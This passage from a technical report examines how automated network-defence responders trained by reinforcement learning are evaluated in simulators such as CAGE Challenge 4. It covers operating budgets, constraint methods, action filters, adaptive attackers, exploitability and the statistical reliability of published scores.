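| IQN | −118 ± 26 | −84 ± 21 |
| Fixed expert rules | −138 ± 18 | −88 ± 15 |
| No action | −178 ± 24 | −285 ± 32 |

FOE-Dreamer lost about half as much as Rainbow, and its results varied less between seeds. Against the cautious attacker, its standard deviation was 15% of its average loss, compared with 20% for Rainbow. Five seeds are too few to show how often training fails. The comparison also slightly favours FOE-Dreamer, because its opponent model trained on a record of the attacker's true actions, which the other methods did not use and a company under real attack would not have.

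The final scores also leave out most of the exposure during training. In three days, each copy can run at most about 518 episodes, or about 4,100 across all eight copies, even if resets and computation take no time. The policy changes after each round, so up to 518 different policies could control the network, far more than the five to ten in the 2020 robot experiments. Gathering the same experience on a single network would take about 24 days, with poorly trained policies in control at the start.

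For this kind of training, it would be useful to report the total loss over all training episodes and the largest drawdown, along with the final score. An owner could let the fixed expert rules defend the network until a learned policy beats them in tests on a copy of the network.

Some unstable behaviour remained after training. Against the cautious attacker, FOE-Dreamer sometimes alternated between isolating and rebooting machines while still uncertain which kind of attacker it faced. Against the opportunistic attacker, it sometimes used both decoys within the first 30 steps and had none left when the attacker moved to another machine. It then had to reboot a machine, which interrupted users. Du and Kiekintveld did not measure how often these failures occurred.

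## Does the defender stay within its operating limits?

An owner can set a *budget* for a responder, the maximum amount of a given kind of disruption, such as downtime, that it may cause in one episode. Unlike a penalty in the reward, exceeding the budget can't be offset by good results against the attacker. With the one-point restore penalty in CAGE Challenge 4, for instance, a responder can restore machines as often as it likes, provided each restore gains more points than it loses.

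Some operating limits, such as a ban on isolating the payroll server, apply to single actions, and a program can check them one action at a time. A budget limits a running total, so a restore that is acceptable early in an episode may exceed the budget later.

### Costs, budgets and prices

Researchers express this as a *constrained decision problem*: find the policy π that maximises the expected reward R(π), subject to

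Cₖ(π) ≤ Bₖ for every type of cost k,

where Cₖ(π) is the expected total of cost k over an episode and Bₖ is its budget. The version in Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, discounts later steps, so a cost counts for less the later it occurs. Discounting doesn't suit a downtime budget. At a common rate of 1% per step, a restore at step 300 would count as only 0.05 of a restore.

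The usual way to solve the problem is to give each cost a price, the *Lagrange multiplier* λₖ, and train the responder to maximise

R(π) − Σ λₖ × [Cₖ(π) − Bₖ].

After each batch of training episodes, the program adjusts the price:

new λₖ = max(0, λₖ + η × [average cost in the batch − Bₖ]).

The step size η sets how fast the penalty per restore changes. Suppose the budget is 50 restores per episode, η is 0.01 and the penalty starts at zero. If the first batch averages 350 restores per episode, the penalty rises to 3, so the responder then loses three points in training for each restore. If it cuts back to 20 restores per episode, the penalty falls by only 0.3 per batch and takes ten batches to return to zero.

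Such a penalty weight rises only after the responder has exceeded the budget, and Yang and colleagues point out that it then lags behind, so costs can swing above and below the limit. They instead use a penalty that grows as the average cost approaches the budget. Its effective weight is 1 / (τ × m), where m is the unused part of the budget and τ is a constant that also caps the weight. With τ = 10, the weight is 0.01 when ten units remain, 0.1 when one unit remains and 1 when a tenth of a unit remains.

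### Why an average is not compliance

Both methods control the average cost, so a responder can meet the constraint and still exceed the budget in many episodes. If four episodes cost 10, 90, 10 and 90 against a budget of 50, the average is exactly 50, but half the episodes exceed the budget. The table compares four responders with that same average.

| Cost of each episode | Mean cost | Violation rate | Total excess | Worst cost |
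| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50, 50, 50, 50 | 50 | 0% | 0 | 50 |
| 51, 51, 51, 47 | 50 | 75% | 3 | 51 |
| 10, 90, 10, 90 | 50 | 50% | 80 | 90 |
| 0, 0, 0, 200 | 50 | 25% | 150 | 200 |

The *violation rate* is the share of episodes that exceed the budget. It is highest for the responder that overspent by only three units in total, and it makes the one with a 200-unit episode look fairly good. The *total excess* adds up the amounts over the limit. *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar, 2025) uses the same kind of sum to measure how far a single action breaks several limits at once. An owner with several budgets should divide each excess by its budget before adding them, because ten extra restores and ten extra firewall changes aren't equally serious. The worst cost in the table is the CVaR over the worst quarter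 of episodes. With hundreds of episodes, an owner could average the worst 5% instead.

The mean cost puts a loose upper bound on the violation rate. The number of restores can't be negative, so a responder that averages 15.5 per episode can exceed 50 in at most 15.5 / 51, or about 30%, of episodes. An owner who needs a tighter limit can define the cost as 1 for an episode that exceeds the budget and 0 otherwise. The expected cost is then the violation rate, so a limit of 0.05 allows violations in one episode in 20. But this gives the responder less to learn from, because exceeding the budget by 1 counts the same as exceeding it by 100.

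### Three budgets on CAGE Challenge 4

Silva (2026), in *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response*, measured how well learned responders keep to budgets on CAGE Challenge 4. The *safety contract* in this study sets three budgets for each 500-step episode:

- 50 restore commands, as a stand-in for downtime
- 10 false-positive responses, which are restores made when the responder sees no sign of an attack
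- 20 firewall changes, which are commands to block or allow traffic between zones.

The five defending agents share each budget, and exceeding any budget breaks the contract. Silva chose the limits as stress-test thresholds and expects a real owner to set different ones. The downtime budget counts commands rather than minutes offline, and the count doesn't show whether the simulator carried out every command.

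The main comparison is between three learned systems. MAPPO-GAT learns from reward alone and represents the network as a graph of machines and zones. C-MAPPO-GAT adds a penalty for using each operating budget and a filter that blocks actions that draw on a budget once it has run out. ACD³-GAT keeps both and also gives the policy the remaining budgets as input, puts extra weight on the worst episodes, tracks the attacker's recent behaviour and ranks actions by the predicted risk to nearby machines. The table also includes three responders that don't learn. One does nothing, one acts at random and one follows simple rules, such as restoring a machine whenever a malicious process appears on it.

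| Responder | Episodes | Mean reward | Mean reward, worst 10% | Restores per episode | Downtime violations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always sleeps | 140 | −6,792 | −8,984 | 0 | 0% |
| Random | 140 | −5,149 | −6,737 | 426.1 | 100% |
| Simple rules | 140 | −8,124 | −10,456 | 115.9 | 100% |
| MAPPO-GAT | 600 | −3,979 | −5,864 | 355.4 | 100% |
| C-MAPPO-GAT | 600 | −6,992 | −9,694 | 15.5 | 0.3% |
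| ACD³-GAT | 600 | −8,144 | −11,074 | 48.2 | 13.8% |

Every system that learned without constraints exceeded the downtime budget in every episode, while C-MAPPO-GAT exceeded it in only 0.3% of episodes. ACD³-GAT, which has extra parts, had more violations and a lower reward than C-MAPPO-GAT, but the study doesn't show which part was responsible.

C-MAPPO-GAT scored about 3,000 points per episode lower than MAPPO-GAT, and ACD³-GAT scored about 4,200 lower. Silva considers such a loss necessary because a responder that always breaks its budget is not fit for use. But both constrained systems also scored below the responder that always sleeps. C-MAPPO-GAT was 200 points lower, which could be chance, and ACD³-GAT was more than 1,300 lower. A responder that does nothing complies perfectly with all three budgets, so a low violation rate is worth little unless the responder also defends the network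 better than doing nothing would.

The reward-only systems were also weak defenders. KEEP scores about −191 on the same challenge. Silva's set-up differs somewhat from the standard one, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but a gap this large suggests that the reward-only systems had barely learned the task. Each main training run lasted 200 episodes, or 100,000 steps, whereas some PPO agents in McFadden and colleagues' case study were still improving after 2.5 million steps on a smaller network. The 100% violation rate therefore comes from systems at an early stage of learning. KEEP averages nearly 80 restores per episode, which would also exceed the budget of 50, though by much less. That average doesn't show how many of its episodes would exceed the budget.

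### Were the 600 episodes a test?

Silva describes the 600 episodes as evaluated episodes, but several details suggest that they are the training runs. The description of the training algorithm gives lengths of 30, 100 and 200 episodes for the main benchmark, and the results have the same lengths. The 600 episodes are three seeds of 200, and the learning curves cover the same 200 episodes. MAPPO-GAT also averaged −3,548 in a separate evaluation on familiar networks, better than its −3,979 in the main results, as one would expect if the main results included the early stages of training.

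If these are training runs, the averages mix untrained policies with trained ones. It would also follow that the filter, more than learning, kept C-MAPPO-GAT within its budget. The penalty weights start at zero and can't rise until the first batch of episodes is complete. An untrained policy acts more or less at random, and the random responder issued 426 restores per episode. But C-MAPPO-GAT had only two violations in 600 episodes, so it must have complied almost from the start, when only the filter could have limited its actions.

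Two violations in 600 episodes is also an imprecise estimate, with a 95% confidence interval that would reach about 1.2% even if the episodes were independent. Episodes from one training run are not independent, because each policy develops from the one before, so three runs provide less evidence than 600 separate tests would. Two further runs of 300 episodes each gave similar violation rates, 0.7% for C-MAPPO-GAT and 14.3% for ACD³-GAT.

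The most convincing result comes from networks with unfamiliar layouts, where C-MAPPO-GAT stayed within the downtime budget in all 120 episodes. With no violations in 120 episodes, the upper confidence limit on its violation rate is about 3%. Its reward was still poor, at −7,286.

The main results give violation rates only for downtime, although the contract covers all three budgets. This can leave out most violations, as a smaller experiment shows. Silva gave ACD³-GAT a learned filter that predicts whether an action will lead to a broken budget within the next 100 steps. Over 100 episodes with one seed, the system broke the downtime budget in 5% of episodes, the false-positive budget in 8% and the firewall budget in 31%. It therefore broke the contract in at least 31% of episodes, and in as many as 44% if no episode broke two budgets.

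The size of those firewall violations is more worrying than their number. Firewall changes averaged 105 per episode, against a budget of 20. Since episodes within the budget had at most 20 changes, the others must have averaged at least 295. The filter was supposed to reject any action that would take a total over its budget, so either the filter or the count can't have worked as described.

### What a filter can hide

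An *action filter* sits between the policy and the network and replaces actions that break a rule. If it blocks every restore once the budget has run out, compliance is partly built in. The rule Silva gives for the main experiment would allow only small violations. All five agents check the same remaining budget at each step, so if 49 restores have already taken place, they can bring the total to 54 at most.

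That makes ACD³-GAT's average of 48.2 restores look less reassuring. If no episode went above 54, more than half of the episodes must have used more than 40 restores. In most episodes, the policy probably came close to the limit and had not learned to use fewer restores.

A filter can also let an attack continue. Suppose a responder uses all 50 of its restores on false alarms by step 200, and the attacker takes over a server at step 300. The filter blocks the restore that would remove the attacker, and the episode still counts as compliant. To detect this, an owner needs to know when each budget ran out and which machines stayed compromised after a blocked action. Silva reports how often an episode was catastrophic, defined by a high average number of alerts. But the responder that always sleeps had no catastrophic episodes either, so this measure can't show that a responder contained the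 attacker.

The *override rate*, the share of proposed actions that the filter replaces, shows how much the policy depends on the filter. Silva's training method records overrides and applies a small penalty for them, but the main results don't include the rate. If a person has to review each override, the rate also measures workload. Five agents can make as many as 2,500 decisions in an episode, so an override rate of 2% would mean up to 50 reviews.

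Filters can also interfere with learning. Brahmanage and colleagues explain that when a filter turns many forbidden actions into the same permitted one, they all produce the same result, so the policy can't learn which was closer to being right. They instead trained a network to convert each action the policy proposes into a permitted one. This cut violations by more than a factor of ten on several control tasks, although they kept a correcting step for the cases the network got wrong. Their method handles limits on single actions and the states they lead to, so enforcing a budget over a whole episode would require an addition to the method.

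### A stress test with a learning attacker

Silva also tested the three learned systems against an adaptive attacker. The responder's policy stayed fixed while the attacker trained against it with PPO for 20 updates. The table shows how the responder's reward changed from its level at the attacker's first update.

| Responder | Largest fall in reward | Change by the last update |
| --- | --- | --- |
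| MAPPO-GAT | 1,147 | −835 |
| C-MAPPO-GAT | 476 | −8 |
| ACD³-GAT | 541 | +680 |

Silva cautiously interprets the smaller falls in reward as a sign that constraints make a responder more robust. But the constrained systems' rewards started so low that they may have had less room to fall. The test also used only one trained policy per system, and ACD³-GAT's reward rose by 680 points against an attacker that had been learning to beat it, so chance alone may move these figures by hundreds of points.

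It also didn't measure violations, so it provides no evidence about compliance under attack. An attacker might want to provoke unnecessary restores rather than lower the reward. Those restores would disrupt users directly and, with a hard filter, use up the restores that the responder needs later.

### Can violations rise while reward stays steady?

Experiments with simulated robots show that they can. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, trained robots to earn reward within a safety limit, then let an attacker slightly alter the sensor readings that the policy received. They measured two things:

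effectiveness = cost under attack − normal cost,

stealthiness = reward under attack − normal reward.

An attack counts as stealthy here if the reward doesn't fall. In one task, a simulated car earns reward for driving fast but incurs a cost whenever it breaks a speed limit or leaves its lane. The most successful attack fed the car false readings chosen to increase its reward. The average reward rose from 561 to 625 while the cost rose from 0.16 to 184, so anyone who watched only the reward would have thought the car was doing better.

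This attack works when breaking the limit brings more reward. Liu and colleagues call a policy *tempting* if it gets more reward than the best policy that stays within the limit. Every tempting policy therefore breaks the limit, so an attacker who pushes the reward high enough also causes violations. The attack increased violations in all six of their tasks, but it was stealthy in only four, because the reward fell sharply in the other two. An older attack, designed to disrupt the robot's actions as much as possible, lowered the reward but often caused few violations, perhaps because a badly controlled robot stays away from the risky areas.

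The attacker in that study had access to the policy's internals. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) showed that, without such access, recordings of safe behaviour and a simulator of the task can be enough. In a driving simulator, the attack raised the average number of speeding steps per drive from 0.01 to 11.93, while the reward fell only from 256.5 to 246.7.

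They also found that total cost can be misleading when an attack cuts episodes short. In a drone task, a stronger attack lowered the average cost per episode from 54.8 to 43.2, although the drone broke its limit more often per step. The drone crashed or otherwise ended its flight earlier, leaving less time for violations to add up. CAGE Challenge 4 avoids this problem because its episodes have a fixed length. In simulators where episodes can end early, evaluations should report violations per step alongside the total.

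Training against such attacks helped in some tests. For the simulated car, Liu and colleagues reduced the cost under attack from 184 to almost zero, while the reward without an attack fell from 561 to about 500. Fan and colleagues tried their own attack, which changed the readings more, on policies Liu's team had trained this way. In one task the cost fell from 97 to about 66, but in another it rose from 66 to between 108 and 210.

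None of these experiments involved a network defender, but the condition that makes the attack possible seems to hold in CAGE Challenge 4. Silva's reward-only systems earned far more reward there than the constrained ones, while exceeding the budget every time. A test for responders would let the attacker aim directly for violations, and the results would include the change in violation rate alongside the change in reward.

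### Alignment score and resilience drop

Some owners care more about which parts of the network the responder protects first than about a fixed limit. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, studied three such priorities: confidentiality (keeping data secret), integrity (preventing unauthorised changes to data) and availability (keeping services running). They added an authentication server, a database server and a web server to CAGE Challenge 2, an earlier and smaller simulation. The ordinary reward does not cover these servers, so a responder can earn a good reward while leaving them undefended.

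They used two measures to judge the responders. The *alignment score* for a priority is the share of steps in which the responder chooses an action that serves it:

alignment score = (steps with an aligned action) / (all steps).

The *resilience drop* measures damage, so lower is better:

resilience drop = Σ wᵢ × (number of successful attacks on server j) × cost(i, j), summed over priorities i and servers j.

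The weights wᵢ are 0.6 for confidentiality and 0.2 each for integrity and availability. Confidentiality depends on the authentication and database servers, integrity on the authentication and web servers, and availability on all three.

Mujtaba and colleagues compared three ways of changing a responder's priorities. *Policy shaping* mixes a trained policy with a second one that prefers aligned actions:

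new policy = (1 − α) × trained policy + α × aligned policy.

With α = 1, the aligned policy takes over completely. An adaptive version sets α to 1 while it detects that a relevant server is compromised, and to 0 otherwise. Neither version needs retraining. The third method retrains the responder with a bonus for aligned actions. The table shows results for a network of 16 machines.

| Responder | Alignment score | Reward | Resilience drop |
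| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitors only, never acts | 0 | −3,199 | 0.61 |
| Trained on reward alone | 0 | −588 | 0.61 |
| Confidentiality, α = 1 | 1.00 | −3,648 | 0.27 |
| Integrity, α = 1 | 1.00 | −3,576 | 0.51 |
| Availability, α = 1 | 1.00 | −5,492 | 0.09 |
| Availability, adaptive α | 0.52 | −1,842 | 0.08 |
| Availability, bonus in training | 0.89 | −1,146 | 0.01 |

The responder trained on reward alone earned by far the highest reward, but the damage to the three servers was as great as if it had only monitored. Neither the reward nor the number of restores would have shown this.

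However, the alignment score is a poor indicator of damage. Three responders had perfect scores, but their resilience drops ranged from 0.09 to 0.51. The adaptive responder chose aligned actions only half as often as the one with α = 1, yet it protected the servers slightly better and lost far fewer points. The perfect scores also largely result from the design, because the aligned policy chooses actions using the same priorities that the score checks.

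Resilience drop depends on its weights, and confidentiality has three times the weight of integrity. This is part of why the integrity-aligned responder, which left the database server undefended, did badly. An owner who cared mainly about integrity would choose different weights and might rate the responder higher.

The mismatch was worse in larger networks. With 46 machines, the integrity-aligned responder still had a perfect alignment score, but it performed worse than the responder that never acts. Its resilience drop was 0.59, compared with 0.56, and its reward was −12,835, compared with −8,343.

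## How much does a defender's score depend on the attacker and the test?

Most tests of responders use an attacker that follows a fixed script. A real attacker can study a responder and change tactics, so these scores may be far too optimistic. Even against the same attacker, a score can depend on details of the test that researchers rarely publish.

### Exploitability

*Exploitability* is the performance a fixed defender loses when the attacker learns the best response to it, meaning the attack policy that does the most damage to that particular defender. The idea comes from game theory. For games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, measure a player's shortfall as

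v* − v(π, b(π)),

where π is the player's policy, b(π) is the opponent's best response to it, v is the player's average score, and v* is the score that perfect play would guarantee. A perfect player has a shortfall of zero.

Nobody knows v* for a simulated network, so security researchers usually measure how far a defender's score drops from its score against a standard scripted attacker to its score against its best response. That drop includes damage that no defender could have prevented. Suppose a responder scores −200 against the script and −1,000 against its best response, while a perfect responder would score −400 against any attacker that adapts to it. The responder's score drops by 800 points when the attacker adapts, but a better responder could avoid at most 600 points of that loss.

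Once the defender's policy is fixed, it becomes part of the simulator, and the attacker faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Solving it exactly requires going through every course the game could take, which Timbers and colleagues call barely feasible for a form of poker with about 10¹⁴ decision points and impossible for one with about 10¹⁶⁰. Testers therefore train attackers and use the most damaging one they find. The true best response does at least as much damage, so measured exploitability is a lower bound, apart from chance variation in the test episodes.

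How close the bound comes to the defender's true worst case depends on the search method. In a simplified poker game where the largest possible gain is known exactly, Timbers and colleagues found that a learned opponent achieved 99% of that gain against a player who acts at random, while an older search method designed for poker achieved 65%. Against a player who always calls, the learned opponent achieved 69% and the older method 99%. A tester should therefore try several kinds of attacker and report the defender's worst result.

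In network defence, the attacker's gain is not always the defender's loss. For example, a thief who copies data may not care how many machines the defender has to restore. Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, define exploitability for such games as the most either side could gain by switching strategy. They rescale payoffs to between 0 and 1, so a value of 0.05 means one side could still gain 5% of the payoff range. An attacker trained for its own gain may not do the most damage to the defender, so the tester has to say which goal the attacker had.

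These calculations take a lot of computing time because every pairing of a defender with an attacker needs many simulated episodes. With 20 policies on each side and 100 episodes per pairing, this takes 40,000 episodes. Lanier and colleagues reduce the computation by simulating mainly the pairings that affect the answer and predicting the others. Their guarantees cover only the attackers in the chosen set, so a low value doesn't rule out a more damaging attacker that nobody has trained.

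### How far a search can fall short

An experiment on CAGE Challenge 2 shows how much a defender's score can depend on how well the tester trains the attacker. In *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026) tested CardiffUni, the responder that won the challenge. They measured the share of steps in which the attacker disrupted the network's most important server. Two scripted attackers never disrupted it. An attacker trained on the simulator's own reward did so in 3% of steps, and one with the same actions but a reward for each stage of progress towards the server did so in 65%.

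The researchers also tested a version of KEEP, first against the original attack actions and then with two more added: denial of service and a stealthier break-in that the responder's monitoring detected 10% of the time instead of 95%. Afterwards they trained KEEP further against the learned attackers.

| Attacker's actions | KEEP's reward | Steps with the server disrupted | Reward after further training | Steps with the server disrupted |
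| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | −42.1 | 0% | −35.9 | 0% |
| With denial of service | −392.4 | 43% | −21.3 | 0% |
| With stealthier break-ins | −757.5 | 71% | −55.2 | 8% |
| With both | −894.1 | 63% | −39.7 | 0% |

KEEP scored −14.9 and −16.8 against the two scripted attackers, so even the first row shows a loss that testing against them did not reveal. In the last row, the trained attacker disrupted the server in only 63% of steps. An attacker with both additions could disrupt it in at least 71% of steps by ignoring denial of service, so the search did not find the strongest attack.

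Further training restored most of KEEP's performance and lowered its score against the scripted attackers by no more than ten points. But Potteiger and colleagues tested the updated KEEP against the attackers it had just trained on. To measure its exploitability, they would have to train new attackers against it.

### Performance against stronger attackers

Exploitability describes how a defender does against the worst-case attacker, but most attackers are weaker. An owner choosing between responders learns more from a curve showing how each one's score changes with the attacker's strength. Suppose one responder scores −150 against a scripted attacker and −900 against a well-trained one, while another scores −250 and −400. The first is better only if attackers rarely adapt.

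Rice and colleagues measured such a curve for KEEP on CAGE Challenge 4. They started from the challenge's standard attacker and wrote an impact-focused one by hand. The new attacker can take the same actions, but it gains control of machines faster and spends more of its time on sabotage. It is also biased toward returning to machines it already fully controls. They created several attackers between the two by varying the strength of that bias.

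| Attacker | KEEP's score |
| --- | --- |
| Standard | −187 |
| Faster, with more sabotage | −317 |
| Same, with 4% preference for controlled machines | −325 |
| Same, 16% | −539 |
| Same, 32% | −773 |
| Same, 48% | −928 |
| Same, 64% (the full impact-focused attacker) | −1,116 |

KEEP's loss grew about sixfold. Its exploitability, measured relative to its loss against the standard attacker, is therefore at least 928 points per episode. It is probably much higher, because the attacker that caused this increase used no learning or search. The loss of H-MARL Expert, the other reference responder, also grew about sixfold, from 136 to 843.

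Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Trident*, trained a language model to write attack programs for the CAGE Challenge 4 simulator, using the results of each program as feedback. The attacks increased the losses of four responders by an average of 628%. In CyberWheel, another network simulator, the same method removed more than 99% of the defender's reward.

A test with many attackers can still be easy. Rice and colleagues also ran KEEP against eight scripted attackers from the Trident project. KEEP scored better against seven of them than against the standard attacker, with losses between 99 and 166 points. Researchers who tested KEEP against only those eight could have described it as robust.

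Additional training against the impact-focused attacker helped KEEP much less than Potteiger and colleagues' training had in the older challenge. The three training seeds recovered, on average, about 25, 72 and 109 of the 928 lost points. With the 32% preference, two of the three seeds ended up worse than the original policy. The experiments used different simulators and training methods, so they don't show why one worked better.

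A defender's score can also be plotted against how much the attacker knows or has practiced. Masukawa and colleagues barred their attack programs from reading hidden facts such as which machines are decoys. Timbers and colleagues gave their poker opponent the other player's exact policy. Potteiger and colleagues' attackers practiced against the responder for 12,500 episodes, far more than an intruder could attempt on a real network without a copy of the defender. Timbers and colleagues suggest that the amount of training an attacker needs is itself a useful measure. For example, a chess player who loses only to one very clever line of play is as exploitable as one who always resigns, but is much harder to beat.

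*The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense* (2024) found that responders trained only against an all-knowing, worst-case attacker learned worse policies than they could have. Responders trained against learning attackers also did well against scripted attackers they had never faced.

### How much of a score is chance?

In their November 2026 audit, Rice and colleagues also examined how reliable CAGE Challenge 4 scores are when the attacker stays the same. They reproduced both reference responders using four random seeds with 100 episodes each. KEEP averaged −191.34 (95% interval −202.61 to −180.07), compared with a published score of −193.68. H-MARL Expert averaged −131.34 (95% interval −140.61 to −122.08), compared with a published score of −129.53.

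Those intervals are about 20 points wide because the responders choose their actions partly at random. KEEP gives each action a probability and then draws one. The official test script fixes the random choices in the simulated network but not the responder's, so running it again gives a different score.

To see how much this matters, Rice and colleagues replayed the same 100 episodes with different random draws by KEEP. Scores for the same episode had a standard deviation of 59.39 points. The difficulty of the episodes varied much less, with a standard deviation of 21.03. The variances are the squares of these numbers, so KEEP's own draws, with everything that followed from them, account for

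59.39² / (59.39² + 21.03²) = 88.9%

of the variance in a single episode's score. The 95% interval runs from 71.6% to 99.8%, because a few episodes with very large swings have a strong influence on the figure.

KEEP's average score over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6.3 points. Two of its four runs differed by 14.9 points, although they used the same policy and the same 100 episodes. The top two entries on the competition's leaderboard scored −113.81 and −118.46, a gap of 4.65 points. If their scores vary as much as KEEP's, each entry would need about 1,400 episodes before that gap exceeded the 95% margin of error.

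Removing the randomness from KEEP's choices doesn't solve the problem, because it in effect creates a different responder. When KEEP always took its most probable action, its score fell from −187 to −552.

The 126.7-point spread between retrained copies of KEEP is in addition to this. Only one of the three copies scored within the interval for the released policy.

### Dropped actions and an unlisted charge

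Part of a CAGE Challenge 4 score has little to do with how well a responder contains an attack. Each restore command carries an unlisted one-point penalty. These penalties total 77.46 points per episode for KEEP (41.4% of its loss) and 37.20 for H-MARL Expert, which accounts for 40.3 of the 50.89 points between the two responders. An owner who doesn't mind restores might therefore see little difference between them.

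The simulator also discards any command that an agent submits before its previous action has finished, and it gives no error message. Under the challenge's instructions, agents should wait, but the standard observations don't show whether an agent is busy. If the discarded command is a restore, the simulator still deducts the point.

KEEP and H-MARL Expert avoid this problem because their developers added a check for busy agents. When Rice and colleagues switched the check off to measure its effect, KEEP lost another 99.58 points per episode and H-MARL Expert another 145.98. H-MARL Expert still carried out the same actions at every step of all 100 episodes, so all of its extra loss came from penalties for restores that never happened.

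Dropped commands can also mislead researchers about how much a supervisor helps each defender. Rice and colleagues added a scripted supervisor that could see which machines the attacker controlled and ordered restores. Against the impact-focused attacker, it recovered 48.7% of the loss that this attacker had added for KEEP, but only 14.0% for H-MARL Expert. H-MARL Expert's agents were busy more often, and only 35.8% of the supervisor's commands to them took effect. When the supervisor waited until an agent was free, recovery rose to 67.3% for KEEP and 58.7% for H-MARL Expert, and most of the apparent difference disappeared.

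### What to publish with a score

Rice and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a CAGE Challenge 4 score disclose five things:

- **Artifact:** the exact policy file and code version, and whether the policy is the released one or a retrained copy.
- **Sampling and spread:** how the policy chooses actions, the seeds for both the simulator and the policy, the number of episodes, and what any "±" figure measures.
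- **Criterion and scenario:** what the score measures, by which rule and in which scenario.
- **Adversary:** which attacker the responder faced, as a limit on every claim about the result.
- **Counting:** whether action counts cover commands submitted or actions carried out, how many restores there were of each kind, and whether the simulator charged for all of them.

None of the five published comparison tables they checked gave all of the first four items. The three tables that ranked responders used only the standard attacker. The meaning of "±" also varied. In one table, KEEP's ±1.42 was the standard deviation between three runs of 500 episodes each. Rice and colleagues measured standard deviations of 49 to 83 points between single episodes.

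The criterion can change a result just as much. If a restore counts as correct when the attacker was on the machine, 45.6% of KEEP's restores were correct. The figure rises to 71.6% if a restore counts as correct when there has been an alert for the machine since its last repair. Some alerts are false or out of date, so the second figure doesn't show how often KEEP removed an attacker.

The audit covers one simulator and two responders, so the specific faults may not exist elsewhere. The first four disclosures still make sense for any simulator, and the fifth makes sense for any simulator in which actions take time.

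### Winning by shutting the network down

A responder can prevent almost every compromise by disconnecting every machine. The simulator described in *NetForge RL* (Jankowski, 2026) reports several measures that help reveal this. *Service uptime* is the share of normal service that stays available, and *mean time to containment* is the average time the responder takes to contain a compromise. The simulator also counts compromised and isolated machines.

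Suppose three responders each defend 20 equally important machines, and an isolated machine counts as down:

| Responder | Compromised machines | Time to containment | Service uptime | Elo change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isolates everything at once | 0 | Almost none | 0% | −16 |
| Isolates two infected machines | 2 | 10 steps | 90% | +12.8 |
| Does nothing, and the attacker disables eight machines | 8 | Never | 60% | +3.2 |

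The first responder scores best on compromises and containment, but nobody can use its network, so it ranks last on uptime, below the responder that does nothing.

The last column uses an Elo rating, a system best known from chess. Before a match, the two ratings give the defender's expected score E, and afterwards

new rating = old rating + K × (S − E),

where S is the actual score and K sets the size of the adjustment. In chess, S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. NetForge RL instead uses the defender's average uptime, and the attacker gets the remainder, so attackers and defenders share one ladder. The table assumes equal ratings, which make E = 0.5, and K = 32. A responder that shuts the network down scores zero and drops down the ladder.

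The reward alone might not keep a responder from shutting down most of the network. In NetForge RL's ransomware scenario, the responder earns 5 points for isolating a compromised machine and loses 2 for isolating a clean one. Leaving aside the reward's other terms, isolating a machine has a positive expected reward whenever the chance that it is infected exceeds 2/7, or about 29%. During a serious outbreak, a responder could judge most machines to be above that threshold.

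Uptime doesn't measure data theft either. An attacker who quietly copies data leaves every service running, so a responder that does nothing can have perfect uptime. Jankowski therefore also reports how much data was stolen.

These measures also depend on the attacker. A simple rule-based defender had 100% uptime against an attacker that tried to break into machines without first scanning them, because such attempts never succeed in this simulator. Against an attacker that scanned first, the same defender had 2.3 compromised machines on average and 90.4% uptime.

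Elo ratings can also miss a weakness that no opponent on the ladder exploits. Timbers and colleagues found that a trained player in a small poker game lost 0.72 points per game to a strong opponent but would have lost about 2.4 to a best response. The trained player was slightly more exploitable than one that acted at random.

NetForge RL also has six short tests of separate skills. The rule-based defender did well at containing clearly visible break-ins, but scored 0.50 out of 1 when it had to find one real alert among false ones. A random defender scored well on avoiding needless isolations because it rarely isolated anything. So far, Jankowski has tried these tests mainly on scripted defenders.

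### Counting the attacker's own failures

A measure can have a reassuring name and still say little about the defender. Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah (2026), in *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models*, tested responders made of two parts, a planner that chooses which part of the network to defend and an executor that chooses the action. Each part was either a policy trained by reinforcement learning or a language model with no extra training. They reported three rates, each a share of all steps:

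- The *compromise rate* counts steps in which the attacker successfully spreads to another machine.
- The *impact rate* counts steps in which the attacker achieves its final goal of disrupting a server.
- The *defence rate* counts steps in which the attacker's action fails for any reason or hits a decoy.

"For any reason" includes mistakes that the defender had nothing to do with. If an attacker's actions fail 60% of the time on their own, a defender that does nothing has a defence rate of 60%. These are the results for a network of 100 machines, where the language model is Qwen3-32B:

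| Planner and executor | Compromise rate (%) | Impact rate (%) | Defence rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both trained by reinforcement learning | 14.88 | 5.10 | 68.38 |
| Language model as planner only | 10.45 | 2.25 | 48.45 |
| Language model as both | 2.25 | 0.25 | 84.70 |

The responder in the second row allowed less spreading and less than half as much disruption as the responder in the first, yet its defence rate was 20 points lower. The definitions suggest this can happen because the defence rate gives a failed scan the same weight as a failed attempt to disrupt a server. Against the second responder, the attacker's actions succeeded in about 52% of steps, but only about 13% were successful spreading or disruption. The other successes must have been lesser actions, such as scans. Against the first responder, about 32% of actions succeeded, and about 20% were successful spreading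 or disruption.

Doppalapudi and colleagues recognise this problem and treat the impact rate as their main measure. The best language model, Llama-3.3-70B, kept the impact rate at or below 0.10% in both roles on networks of 15, 100 and 1,010 machines. But each language-model result comes from 20 episodes of 100 steps with one common seed, so 0.10% is two steps out of 2,000. All the responders also faced the same scripted attacker, so their exploitability is unknown.

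### From the simulator to a production network

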